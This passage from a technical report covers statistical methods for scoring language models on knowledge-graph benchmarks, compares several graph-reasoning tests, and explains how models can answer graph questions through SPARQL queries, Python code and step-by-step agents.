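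```
standard error = square root of (score × (1 − score) / number of questions)
```

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. At a score of 0.50 the standard error is 0.05, so the interval is about 10 points either way. At 0.12 it is about 6 points either way.

The formula fails at the extremes. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that a model that gets every question wrong receives an interval of zero width, as if its true score were certain to be zero. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula available in the free Python library SciPy.

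| Correct out of 100 | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 to 0.000 | 0.000 to 0.037 |
| 12 | 0.056 to 0.184 | 0.070 to 0.198 |
| 50 | 0.402 to 0.598 | 0.404 to 0.596 |
| 97 | 0.937 to 1.003 | 0.915 to 0.990 |

So a model that found none of 100 paths might still find one in thirty.

A gap between two scores is less certain than either score, because both can be off. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap would be the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For scores near 0.50, the interval around the gap would then be about 14 points either way. Chance alone produces a gap of more than about two standard errors less than 5% of the time. Five gaps from the benchmark, all with real names, are as follows.

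| Comparison | Scores | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, triple retrieval: triple list and JSON-LD | 0.98, 0.67 | 6.3 |
| Nova Pro, shortest path: Turtle and triple list | 0.50, 0.15 | 5.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, highest-degree node: Turtle and triple list | 0.59, 0.37 | 3.2 |
| Counting links, triple list: Llama 3.3 70B and Nova Lite | 0.54, 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, counting links: JSON and triple list | 0.55, 0.49 | 0.9 |

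Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same kind of run. In their text, Markowitz and colleagues average the runs with real and invented names. They report 61.5% for Claude on the highest-degree node with Turtle, while their full results list the two runs separately, at 0.59 and 0.64. Comparing that average with the 0.37 for the triple list, which comes from only one kind of run, would overstate the gap. The average also covers 100 distinct questions rather than 200, because the second run repeats the first run's questions with the names changed.

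### Many comparisons and repeated questions

The gap between Llama 3.3 70B and Nova Lite is the widest of the 15 pairwise gaps among the six larger models on that task. The widest of 15 gaps will often exceed two standard errors even if all six models are equally good. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and found at least one "significant" difference in 19% of the runs, rather than the intended 5%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 15 pairs, a gap then has to reach about 2.9 standard errors, and this one is only 2.2.

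Mandujano Reyes also compared six real models on 1,497 shared questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Their scores lay within 5.3 points of one another. Five of the 15 pairs of models seemed to differ, and three still did after the correction. KG-LLM-Bench involves far more comparisons. Seven models, five tasks and ten pairs of formats make 350 comparisons of formats alone, so about 17 would pass the 5% threshold by chance if formats made no difference.

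Averaging over formats gives each model 500 answers per task, but these are five answers to each of 100 questions. They are not independent, because a question about a hub with a dozen links is hard in every format. Miller calls such groups clusters, and found that allowing for them made the standard error 1.88 times as large on MGSM, a mathematics test that puts the same questions in several languages. For a score near 0.50 on counting links, 500 independent answers would give an interval of 4 points either way. If the five answers to each question were always all right or all wrong, the interval would be 10 points either way. The six larger models spanned 9 points, from 0.41 to 0.50, so their published averages are not enough to rank them.

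One way to allow for clusters is to resample whole questions. A program draws 100 questions at random from the 100, with repeats allowed, keeps all the answers to each question together, and recalculates the gap. It does this thousands of times to see how much the gap varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrases of the same question. It also cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model tests are 40% to 60% too small.

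The averages over all tasks and models are more reliable, because each format's average covers 3,500 answers (500 questions for each of seven models). JSON's lead of 0.007 over the triple list is still within the noise. Even if the two formats gave different results on only one answer in ten, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.005. Turtle and JSON-LD score 0.06 to 0.08 lower than these two formats, and that gap is larger than the noise even if the seven models' answers to a question count as a single observation.

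### Comparing on the same questions

When two models, or two formats, face the same questions, the tester can compare them question by question. Suppose they answer 100 questions with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 40 | 15 |
| A wrong | 5 | 40 |

A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.45. If we treat the scores as separate samples, the 10-point gap has an interval from −4 to 24, which includes zero. But A and B did equally well on 80 questions, which don't help to tell them apart. Of the other 20, A won 15 and B won 5. If we take the difference on each question (1, 0 or −1) and use the standard error of those differences, the interval is 1 to 19. A simpler check is the chance that 20 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 15 to 5, which is about 4%. By either check, A is probably better.

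Averages alone are not enough for this calculation. Claude's 0.55 with JSON and 0.49 with the triple list could mean that JSON won on six questions and never lost, which a fair coin would match about 3% of the time. They could also mean that JSON won on 20 questions and lost on 14, which could easily happen by chance. Testers should therefore publish the result for every question.

Adding questions helps more than pairing does. Miller gives a formula for the smallest gap that a test will usually detect. With the values from his worked example, a test of 100 questions, each answered once, would detect a gap of about 19 points four times out of five. Detecting a 5-point gap that often would take about 1,400 questions. Generating that many from a graph is easy, so the only real expense is running the models. With 100 questions, asking each one ten times and averaging the results would lower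 the detectable gap from 19 points to about 11. Miller advises against getting steadier answers by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, because this changes the behaviour under test.

### What to report

A reader needs the following to interpret a score:

- The score for each task, separately for each format and, on the highest-degree node task, for each direction. A mean over tasks depends on which tasks the tester happened to include.
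- The floor for each task, calculated from the answer key by scoring the commonest answer and any shortcut such as naming the most frequent entity.
- A 95% interval, by the Wilson formula when there are only a few hundred questions, and the number of different questions behind it. For a comparison, the counts of questions that only one side got right.
- The matching rule, with the share of replies from which the program could extract no answer.
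- The size of the graph in triples and tokens, and how the tester sampled it.
- Whether the model could write out its working, and the limit on its length.

For example, a tester might write, "Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.59 (interval 0.49 to 0.68) on 100 highest-degree-node questions, where the floor is about 0.10. The input was 200 triples in Turtle with real names, about 8,200 tokens. We asked for a short answer and scored it by exact match."

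## Making the questions hard enough for current models

Each graph that Markowitz and colleagues used takes up about 2,600 tokens when written as a list of triples. Several current models accept prompts of a million tokens, and a reasoning model can copy out all 200 triples before it answers. A test for such models needs larger graphs, longer paths, longer prompts or more distracting text. Changing these one at a time helps, because they don't all affect the same kinds of question.

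### Three harder tests

OpenAI published GraphWalks in 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes it as a test that fills the prompt with a directed graph whose entities are named with meaningless codes. A breadth-first question asks which entities a search from a given start reaches after a set number of steps. A parents question asks which entities link to a given one. Both kinds of question are answered with a list, which is scored by F1.

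In the worked graph, the parents of the Northern League are Arvenia, Belmora, Dravia and Fenwick, so a reply that leaves out Fenwick scores 0.86. A search from Arvenia that follows links forwards reaches Belmora, Corlund and the Northern League after one step and only Tesh after two. For a question about depth two, "Tesh" scores 1 and a list of everything within two steps scores 0.40. The published wording was ambiguous about whether to include closer entities, so Anthropic asks for the entities at exactly the given depth. Anthropic also changed the scoring for questions whose correct answer is an empty list, such as the parents of Arvenia, so that an empty reply scores 1 instead of 0.

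Zhang and colleagues' GrAlgoBench has 2,700 questions, 50 for each of its nine tasks at each of six graph sizes. The smallest graphs have 8 to 15 entities and the largest 121 to 160. The graphs are samples of real networks of streets, airports, co-authors and Wikipedia pages, plus the knowledge graph DBpedia for one task. Most models answered every question eight times, and a few expensive ones four times. GrAlgoBench reports how often at least one reply was right and how often the majority answer was right. The first measure is generous, because a model with a one-in-ten chance of being right on each reply would score 57% with eight tries.

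*GraphNIAH* uses citations between scientific papers published since April 2026, too recent for the tested models to know from training. Each prompt contains two or four separate groups of papers, with 100 to 250 papers in a group. There are three kinds of question:

- whether one paper connects to another through citations, followed in either direction
- which of four candidate papers connects to a given one
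- how many papers connect to a given one

Each paper has a paragraph that gives its title, authors, date and references. A program shuffles these paragraphs with enough unrelated text to bring the prompt close to 200,000 tokens. The unrelated text is computer code, essays, books, Wikipedia passages or further groups of papers.

To make sure the model has to search, the program builds each group around a chain that extends past both ends of the path. For a path of four papers, it uses a chain of ten, with the start in fourth place and the target in seventh. A model that sets out in the wrong direction needs three steps to find the dead end, as many as it needs to reach the target. The program then attaches other papers until the group is full. It never creates a loop, so there is only one route between any two papers.

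| Test | Graph size | Path length | Prompt length | Distracting text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphWalks | grows with the prompt | set in the question | up to about 1 million tokens | the rest of the graph |
| GrAlgoBench | 8 to 160 entities | varies with the graph | up to 64,000 tokens, through longer names | the rest of the graph |
| *GraphNIAH* | 100 to 250 papers per group | 3 to 31 links | 200,000 to 922,000 tokens | other groups and unrelated text |

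### Collecting parents and searching outward

The table gives GraphWalks F1 scores out of 100 from Anthropic's June 2026 card. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, so its scores should be similar.

| Model | Parents, 256,000 tokens | Parents, 1 million | Breadth-first, 256,000 | Breadth-first, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96 | 97.5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
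| Claude Mythos Preview | 99.9 | 95.5 | 85.7 | 74.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.3 | 83.3 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.1 | 58.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 |

To answer a parents question, a model must find incoming links, which are scattered through the text. Models from 2024 had trouble with such links in graphs of 200 triples. But Mythos 5 made almost no mistakes at 256,000 tokens, which would hold nearly 20,000 triples at 13 tokens each. In four of its five runs it missed one entity on one question, and in the fifth it missed nothing.

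Breadth-first questions were harder for every model at both lengths. Each step of the search needs a new round of lookups, and a model that misses a link early can miss everything beyond it. From the shorter to the longer prompts, Mythos 5 dropped only 2.5 points on parents and 11.7 on breadth-first search. GPT-5.5 dropped about 30 points on both, so at a million tokens it was already failing at the lookup. The longer prompts also contain larger graphs, so the scores don't separate the effect of prompt length from that of graph size.

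The comparison between companies is less certain than it looks in the table. GPT-5.5's scores come from OpenAI, and Anthropic's changes to the prompt and the formula can only have helped its own models or made no difference. The June scores also no longer show the most that models can do, because in September Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) presents as the company's most capable model at the time.

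### Larger graphs

On GrAlgoBench, scores fell steadily as the graphs grew. Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, gave at least one correct reply to nearly every question on the smallest graphs, 87% of questions on graphs with 31 to 50 entities, 59% at 81 to 120, and 47% at 121 to 160. A majority of its replies were correct for 98% of questions on the smallest graphs, 63% at 31 to 50 entities, and 27% at 81 to 120. Zhang and colleagues report that most models scored below 50% on graphs with more than 120 entities.

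That average covers nine tasks that vary widely in difficulty. On the largest graphs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave at least one correct reply to 86% of the enumeration questions, which include finding the highest degree. The figure was 54% for exploration questions, such as how many streets lie a given number of steps away, and 10% for questions suited to greedy methods, such as finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every street. A knowledge-graph test asks mostly enumeration and exploration questions, so the average overstates how hard such a test is.

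Two of the tasks resemble the questions in this kind of test. In one, the model has to find the highest degree in a network of Dublin streets. In the other, it has to find the diameter (the length of the longest of the shortest paths) of a piece of DBpedia. The table gives the share of questions on which the majority answer was right.

| Model | Highest degree, 31–50 entities | Highest degree, 51–80 | Diameter, 31–50 | Diameter, 51–80 |
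|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning off | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Markowitz and colleagues tested seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B. The three reasoning models above it are much better at both tasks, although all three have fewer parameters. Still, the larger graphs average only about 22 more entities, and that was enough to cut Qwen3 32B's highest-degree score almost in half.

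To find out why reasoning models fail, Zhang and colleagues had one language model split each wrong reply into sections and another label the mistakes. Three postgraduates checked a sample. On exploration questions, 5.5% of Qwen3 32B's mistakes were a poor choice of method, and 35.3% were errors in carrying out a suitable method, such as skipping an entity or updating a list wrongly. About 21% were misreadings of the graph. The remaining 37.7% were needless repetition, which doesn't by itself make an answer wrong. Excluding repetition, errors in carrying out the method account for more than half of the mistakes and misreadings for about a third.

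A single missed street can make a model's answer wrong. One question asked how many of 15 London streets were exactly four steps from Westwell Road Approach. Qwen3 32B searched correctly for three steps, but left out Cleveland Road when it listed the streets that meet Ellison Road. Cleveland Road was the only one of the 15 exactly four steps away, so the model answered 0 instead of 1.

A model must avoid such slips to count every reachable paper correctly. In *GraphNIAH*, group size strongly affected counting, but chain length had no consistent effect. The table shows the share of exact answers, and most of the figures are based on 29 to 40 questions.

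| Model | 100 papers | 150 | 200 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% | 55% | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71% (7 questions) | 25% (8 questions) | 20% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 52% | 16% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 8% | 0% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and three Qwen3.5 models | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Getting 79% of the counts right at 100 papers requires very reliable lookups. If the misses were independent, Gemini 3.8 Flash would have to find each of the 99 other papers about 99.8% of the time. The same rate would give 55% at 250 papers, but the model got only 25%, so its lookups must also have become less reliable as the group grew.

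The four models with no correct counts missed by more than one or two. In a separate run of 100 counting questions, 98 of GPT-5.6 Luna's answers were too low, and its typical answer was 30% of the true number, compared with 16% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 55 exactly right and another 9 within 10% of the true number, but 18 of its replies contained no number.

### Longer prompts around the same graph

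Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of prompt length alone by keeping the graph at 80 entities and 200 links and lengthening the names, which increased the prompt from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. On one task, finding three mutually linked entities with the highest total weight, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 100% to 22% and gpt-oss-120b from 68% to 10%.

Longer names also lengthen a model's written working, which may explain much of the fall. The prompts list 80 entities and 200 links with two names each, so a 64,000-token prompt has roughly 130 tokens per name. Copying out the links once would take over 50,000 tokens, and the benchmark's general limit on a reply was 32,768 tokens. A model could invent abbreviations, but it would have to keep track of those too.

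*GraphNIAH* lengthened the prompt with text unrelated to the graph. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 38% at 200,000 tokens, 44% at 500,000 and 40% at 922,000, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71%, 64% and 60%. Neither change is statistically significant, but with only 50 questions at each of the longer lengths, the test could easily miss a real decline as large as Gemini's 11-point drop, which is about 1.3 standard errors. The kind of filler made no clear difference either. Other groups of papers, which look just like the relevant ones, distracted the models no more than Linux source code did.

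The most informative way to lengthen a prompt is to add triples. Adding filler makes the model slower and more expensive to run but seems to make the question only slightly harder.

### Longer paths and the retreat to "no"

Path length had the strongest effect on whether models could tell that two papers were connected. The table covers only connected pairs, so the right answer was always yes. Each figure is based on 14 to 21 questions, and path length includes the papers at both ends.

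| Model | 4 papers | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 79% | 35% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 64% | 35% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not run | 93% | 15% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 88% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 88% | 7% | 0% | 0% |

When the papers were not connected, every model except Gemini 3.8 Flash was right at least 93% of the time at every length. On long paths, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models answered "no" to almost everything. Half of the pairs were unconnected, so answering this way scored about 50%, no better than chance. At 32 papers, Gemini 3.8 Flash instead answered "yes" to every connected pair and to 64% of the unconnected ones.

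A model may answer "no" because it searched everything but overlooked a link, or because it gave up early. An experiment with the multiple-choice questions helps to separate these two causes. Each question originally offered four papers, exactly one of which was reachable. The researchers then added a fifth option to the same 100 questions, that none of the papers was reachable. This was never the right answer, so a model that had found the path had no reason to change its reply.

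| Model | Four options | With "none of these" | Average tokens written, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 68% | 14% | 639 and 306 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 72% | 15% | 19,620 and 10,955 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97% | 97% | 5,272 and 5,703 |

Luna and Qwen3.5 35B chose the new option about 85 times out of 100. They also wrote about half as much, which suggests that they stopped searching sooner once a negative answer was available. Some of their earlier correct answers may not have come from a complete search. Papers that cite one another tend to share a subject, so a model could pick the candidate whose title seems most related to the starting paper. *GraphNIAH* acknowledges this possibility but does not test for it.

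Because "none of these" was always a wrong answer, the experiment could not detect a model that is too reluctant to choose it. Gemini 3.8 Flash might be such a model, since it tends to say that unconnected pairs are connected. Testers who offer this option should make it the right answer on a known share of the questions and report the score on those separately.

### More reasoning

The main *GraphNIAH* runs used the models' low reasoning-effort setting. The researchers also gave the same 100 questions, a mix of all three kinds, to three models at each of three effort settings. The table shows the scores and, in brackets, the average number of tokens per reply.

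| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% (800) | 39% (1,900) | 48% (6,700) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71% (23,000) | 75% (29,000) | 66% (38,000) |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 40% (15,000) | 39% (17,000) | 40% (16,000) |

They conclude that more effort does not reliably help, but the result differs by model. Luna answered ten more questions correctly at high effort than at low, and it still got right every question it had gotten right at low effort, which would be very unlikely by chance. The setting barely changed how much Qwen3.5 35B wrote, so its flat scores are weak evidence about the effect of more reasoning. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote much more without improving.

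Luna's low-effort replies were probably too short for the counting questions. Naming 150 papers at ten tokens each would alone take 1,500 tokens, about twice the length of its average reply. This fits Tomlinson and colleagues' finding that models need to write out more reasoning as the graph grows. But longer replies aren't enough, since Qwen3.5 35B wrote about 16,000 tokens per reply and also got no counts right.

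Models use part of the extra text to check their work. Zhang and colleagues split replies into segments at words such as "wait" and "but", and had a language model decide which segments checked earlier work and whether each check found a mistake. Checks made up a large part of the replies, but in most cases fewer than 30% of them found an error. At least 88% of the tokens in a correct reply came before the correct answer first appeared, so models wrote little after reaching it.

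The researchers call this overthinking. The 30% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the checked steps were wrong, because checking a correct step can't reveal an error. The many execution slips in the wrong replies are better evidence that the checking doesn't work well.

### High scores on GraphWalks, low scores on GraphNIAH

Mythos 5 scored 91 on breadth-first questions in prompts of 256,000 tokens, while half the models in *GraphNIAH* could not count a single group correctly in shorter prompts. The design of the two tests partly explains this difference.

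GraphWalks and *GraphNIAH* differ most in their scoring rules. A model that finds 90 of 100 entities and adds no wrong ones gets an F1 of 0.95 on GraphWalks, but if it reports a count of 90 it gets 0 on *GraphNIAH*. Luna's typical count is 30% of the correct number. If it had listed that share of the papers and no others, its F1 would be 0.46.

The tests also cover different models at different settings. *GraphNIAH* included no Claude models. GPT-5.5, the only OpenAI model in Anthropic's table, ran at a very high reasoning setting, while the GPT-5.6 models ran at a low one. GraphWalks also requires a list as the answer, so a model can't default to "no".

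Other explanations are guesses. Long paths made most models fail the yes/no questions, and GraphWalks may involve fewer steps, but Anthropic does not report the depth of its questions. The long dead ends in the citation graphs may make them harder to search than a graph with many alternative routes. Looking up a paper by title in reference lists may be harder than matching a code, although the small effect of filler suggests that clutter is not the main problem.

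GrAlgoBench offers a rough check on how much the scoring matters, because one of its tasks is a breadth-first question whose answer is a count. On graphs of 121 to 160 entities, much smaller than those in GraphWalks, the majority answer was right on 33% of the questions for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13% for GPT-5 mini and 10% for Qwen3 32B. These models are a year older than those in Anthropic's table, which could also explain the low scores. Running one model at one setting on the same graphs, once for a list and once for a count, would show how much the scoring matters.

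### The KG-LLM-Bench questions and newer models

None of these three tests reuses the questions of Markowitz and colleagues, and it is unclear whether anyone has rerun KG-LLM-Bench on reasoning models. Its graphs of 200 triples are about as large as the middle sizes in GrAlgoBench, which average 158 links at 51 to 80 entities and 269 at 81 to 120. At the smaller of those sizes, gpt-oss-20b found the highest degree on 83% of the questions. The leading models of 2026 are much stronger. Their near-perfect scores on the parents task, in prompts about a hundred times as long, suggest they would make few mistakes on triple retrieval or on counting a dozen incoming links. Shortest paths are harder to predict, because a model that can reach an entity may still not give the shortest route to it.

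A tester who wants to compare strong models can start with a graph of 200 triples and repeatedly multiply its size by ten until the best model regularly makes mistakes. A list of 2,000 triples takes about 26,000 tokens, and a list of 20,000 takes about 260,000. Counting questions should get harder mainly as the number of links to count grows, and path questions as the distance between the two entities grows. A larger graph doesn't guarantee either, so the tester has to choose questions with larger counts and longer paths at each size. In *GraphNIAH*, paths of 8 and 16 papers separated the models best, while nearly all the models succeeded on paths of 4.

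## Letting the model query the graph instead of reading it

A model with access to a database can write a query, let the database run it, and report the result instead of reading the triples itself. The query is usually written in SPARQL, the W3C's standard query language for linked data. A SPARQL query looks like a few triples with gaps in them. Each gap has a name that starts with a question mark, and the database finds all the values that fit the gaps. In the queries below, `ex:` marks names from the worked graph.

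### The four kinds of question in SPARQL

Triple retrieval and link counting each take a one-line query. The first query checks whether Corlund belongs to the Northern League and returns false. The second counts the League's incoming "member of" links and returns 4.

```
ASK { ex:Corlund ex:memberOf ex:NorthernLeague }

SELECT (COUNT(?s) AS ?n) { ?s ex:memberOf ex:NorthernLeague }
```

To count neighbours, the next query finds the League's neighbours in either direction, keeps those with an outgoing "borders" link, and returns 2:

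```
SELECT (COUNT(DISTINCT ?e) AS ?n) {
  { ex:NorthernLeague ?r ?e } UNION { ?e ?r ex:NorthernLeague }
  ?e ex:borders ?other
}
```

The word DISTINCT makes the database count each neighbour once, even one like Arvenia that borders two countries.

For the highest total degree, the query lists every entity once for each of its links, groups the list by entity and sorts the groups by size:

```
SELECT ?e (COUNT(*) AS ?n) {
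  { ?e ?r ?o } UNION { ?s ?r ?e }
}
GROUP BY ?e ORDER BY DESC(?n) LIMIT 1
```

The query returns the Northern League, with 4 links. With only the part before UNION, it counts outgoing links and returns Arvenia instead. With only the part after UNION, it counts incoming links. Models reading the graph in a prompt did much worse on the incoming question than on the outgoing one, but the two are equally easy as queries. LIMIT 1 keeps a single row, so if two entities tie for first place, the result leaves one out.

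Standard SPARQL can also test whether a path exists:

```
ASK { ex:Corlund (!ex:none|!^ex:none)+ ex:Estoria }
```

Here `ex:none` is an invented relation that no triple uses, so "anything except `ex:none`" matches every link. The sign `^` crosses a link backwards, the bar means "or", and the plus sign means "one or more times". The query returns true, but it gives neither the entities on the path nor the path's length. To get those, a model has to ask for a path of one link, then of two, and so on until the database finds something. For Corlund and Estoria the third attempt succeeds, with Tesh and Dravia in the gaps:

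```
SELECT ?x ?y {
  ex:Corlund (!ex:none|!^ex:none) ?x .
  ?x (!ex:none|!^ex:none) ?y .
  ?y (!ex:none|!^ex:none) ex:Estoria
}
```

Some databases add a shortest-path command of their own. A model that may write Python can use the NetworkX library, which needs one call once the triples are in a list:

```
import networkx as nx
G = nx.Graph([(s, o) for s, r, o in triples])
nx.shortest_path(G, "Corlund", "Estoria")
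```

This version suits only path questions. `nx.Graph` keeps at most one link between any two entities, so an entity's degree would be its number of neighbours rather than its number of links in the full graph.

### Errors in translation

The database counts exactly no matter how large the graph is, so a wrong answer usually comes from a wrong query. The table shows some mistakes a model could make on the worked graph.

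| Question | Mistake in the query | Result | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many incoming "member of" links does the League have? | subject and object swapped | 0 | 4 |
| The same | a variable in place of the League | 5 | 4 |
| How many of the League's neighbours have an outgoing "borders" link? | DISTINCT left out | 3 | 2 |
| Which entity has the highest total degree? | only outgoing links | Arvenia | Northern League |
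| Is (Dravia, member of, Northern League) in the graph? | relation misspelt | false | true |

None of these queries causes an error, because SPARQL treats an unknown relation as one that no triple uses. A model that misspelt every relation would therefore answer "no" to every triple retrieval question and score 0.50 on a balanced test. Testers should report accuracy on true and false triples separately here too.

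In *Code-on-Graph*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) list what makes SPARQL hard for language models: matching the question's words to the names in the graph, combining several triples into one pattern, using variables consistently, and getting the syntax exactly right. Matching is trivial on the worked graph, which has four relations, but it becomes the main difficulty in a large graph, where many relations have similar names.

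### Written reasoning and code on the same graphs

*Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* presents GraphGym, which directly compares the two ways of answering. In one setting, the model reasons in writing about a graph in its prompt. In another, it receives only a file name and writes a program that loads the graph and solves the task. The 202 tasks draw on 40 classical graph problems, such as shortest path, and 60 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Nearly three quarters of the tasks combine two to four of these problems. The developers generated graphs with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 entities and tested models released up to early 2026.

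The table gives exact-match scores for two of the models, in per cent. The rows marked "adjusted" leave out questions that produced no usable output.

| Model and setting | 10 entities | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, written reasoning | 31.7 | 14.2 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, code with a file | 71.3 | 67.3 | 65.8 | 42.6 |
| The same, adjusted | 71.3 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 72.9 |
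| o4-mini, written reasoning | 83.5 | 57.6 | 34.4 | 20.2 |
| o4-mini, code with a file | 85.9 | 81.9 | 79.0 | 49.5 |
| The same, adjusted | 85.9 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 84.7 |

The unadjusted code scores drop at 10,000 entities, apparently because they count questions that were never generated as wrong answers. The developers blame programs that ran out of time, but they managed to generate graphs for only 118 of the 202 tasks at that size. Each task comes in two wordings, so 168 of the 404 questions had no graph, and four models, including both in the table, have exactly 168 recorded errors. The numbers also match at 100 entities (18 missing questions and 18 errors) and at 1,000 (32 and 32). Without the missing questions, the programs did about as well on 10,000 entities as on 10, although the developers note that the remaining tasks at the largest size are slightly easier.

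Written reasoning gets less accurate as graphs grow, but the final drop, at 10,000 entities, is partly due to prompt length. A sparse graph of that size takes about 117,000 tokens, and Qwen2.5 72B accepts at most 32,768. It answered only about two dozen questions there and got two right. On prompts that fit, its score fell from 31.7% at 10 entities to 9.5% at 1,000. Leaving out the missing questions raises o4-mini's score from 20.2% to about 34%, still far below its score with code.

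In a third setting, the model received the graph in the prompt and had to write a program, which meant copying the graph into its code. On average, the models copied it correctly only 54.5% of the time. When the developers required both a correct copy and a correct program, the average score fell from 39.0% to 24.5%. A tester who wants to measure only query-writing should supply the graph as a file or database.

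On classical problems at 10 entities, the best model with code scored 97.8%, while strong models scored 72.5% to 85.0% on the LeetCode problems. NetworkX has ready-made functions for many classical problems, so a model often only has to call the right one. All four kinds of question on the worked graph are classical, so a test that allows code will show little difference between strong models on them.

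Combining problems did lower the code scores. Averaged over model families, the score with a file fell from 74.1% on single problems to 52.9% on combinations of four. Describing the problem as a real-world story, with no graph terms, lowered the score by only 3.5 points. So these models usually recognised the graph problem behind a description but had more trouble when one answer depended on several such problems.

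### WebQSP, CWQ and MetaQA

Most tests on large stored graphs use older sets of questions. WebQSP has 4,737 questions, which usually need one or two hops, as *PGDA-KGQA* (2025) reports. Its makers took the questions from Google's search suggestions and paired them with SPARQL queries on Freebase. ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) has 34,689, some of which need four hops. According to *Less but Sufficient* (2026), it extends WebQSP's queries in four ways:

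- composition, which replaces a name with a description of it
- conjunction, which adds a second condition, as in "Which member of the Northern League has Tesh as its official language?"
- comparison, which adds a limit on a number or date
- superlative, which asks for the largest, latest and so on

MetaQA asks questions about films. *GRAIL* (2025) reports that the MetaQA graph has 135,000 triples and 43,000 entities but only nine relations. A system has few relations to choose from at each step, so MetaQA mostly tests whether it can follow a chain of them. WebQSP tests choosing the right relation among many, and CWQ tests both skills and adds conditions on the answer.

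### Agents that search step by step

An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, reading each result before deciding on the next call. Terrenzi and Ayvaz (2026), in *Delegate or Pay*, follow one through the WebQSP question "who is the head coach of inter milan?" It goes like this:

1. The agent asks for the relations of Inter Milan. Freebase has 199, and the agent follows the one for the team's managers.
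2. That relation leads to 73 records, each with a manager, a start date and sometimes an end date.
3. The agent keeps the records whose term has no end date or the latest one, which leaves three.
4. It picks the latest start date and answers Walter Mazzarri, who started in 2013.

Earlier agents either discarded most of the relations and entities in long lists at each step, which risked losing the answer, or read nearly everything. Terrenzi and Ayvaz have a small, cheap model read the lists and choose only among given options, while a larger model plans the search and sees a short summary of each result. They report accuracy comparable to Search-on-Graph, the best earlier agent that needs no training, with the larger model reading four to six times fewer tokens.

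The next table compares two other systems of 2026 with the same language models answering from memory.

| Language model | Use of the graph | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 62.2% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, further trained | search tool (Search-on-Graph-R1) | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | none | 75.3% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Python programs (Code-on-Graph) | 88.7% | 79.1% |

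The rows without a graph show how much of a WebQSP score can come from memory. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the graph adds 13 points on WebQSP and 26 on CWQ.

Sun and colleagues trained their model in two stages. First it imitated searches by a model with 235 billion parameters, which could see the SPARQL query behind each question. Then it searched on its own and received a reward only for exactly correct answers, slightly reduced if it searched too often. It needed 2.3 searches per correct answer on WebQSP and 4.8 on CWQ. Without this training, Llama 3.1 8B scored about 50% on WebQSP with the search tool, less than when it answered from memory.

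Ding and colleagues' system works on one part of a question at a time. It retrieves the neighbourhood of an entity, describes the entity and relation types there as Python classes, and has the model write a program over them. The program can perform operations that a fixed set of tools may lack, such as finding the second-largest state. If a program returns nothing, the system treats that as an error and has the model try again. This rule catches misspelt relations, but it would also reject a correct empty result, such as when no entities link to Arvenia.

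Other agents write a single SPARQL query after exploring. In an example from *KGVoyager* (Wisam and Li, 2026), the question is how many papers a certain author published at a certain conference. The agent finds the graph's names for the author, the conference and the authorship relation, but a search for "published" returns only relations for journals and books. It then inspects the conference's links, finds the relation that links papers to it, and runs a COUNT query, which returns 1. The agent used nine of its ten steps to find names and relations. *KG-Reasoner* (Wang and Yu, 2026) trains a model to back up to an earlier entity when a route seems unlikely to lead to the answer.

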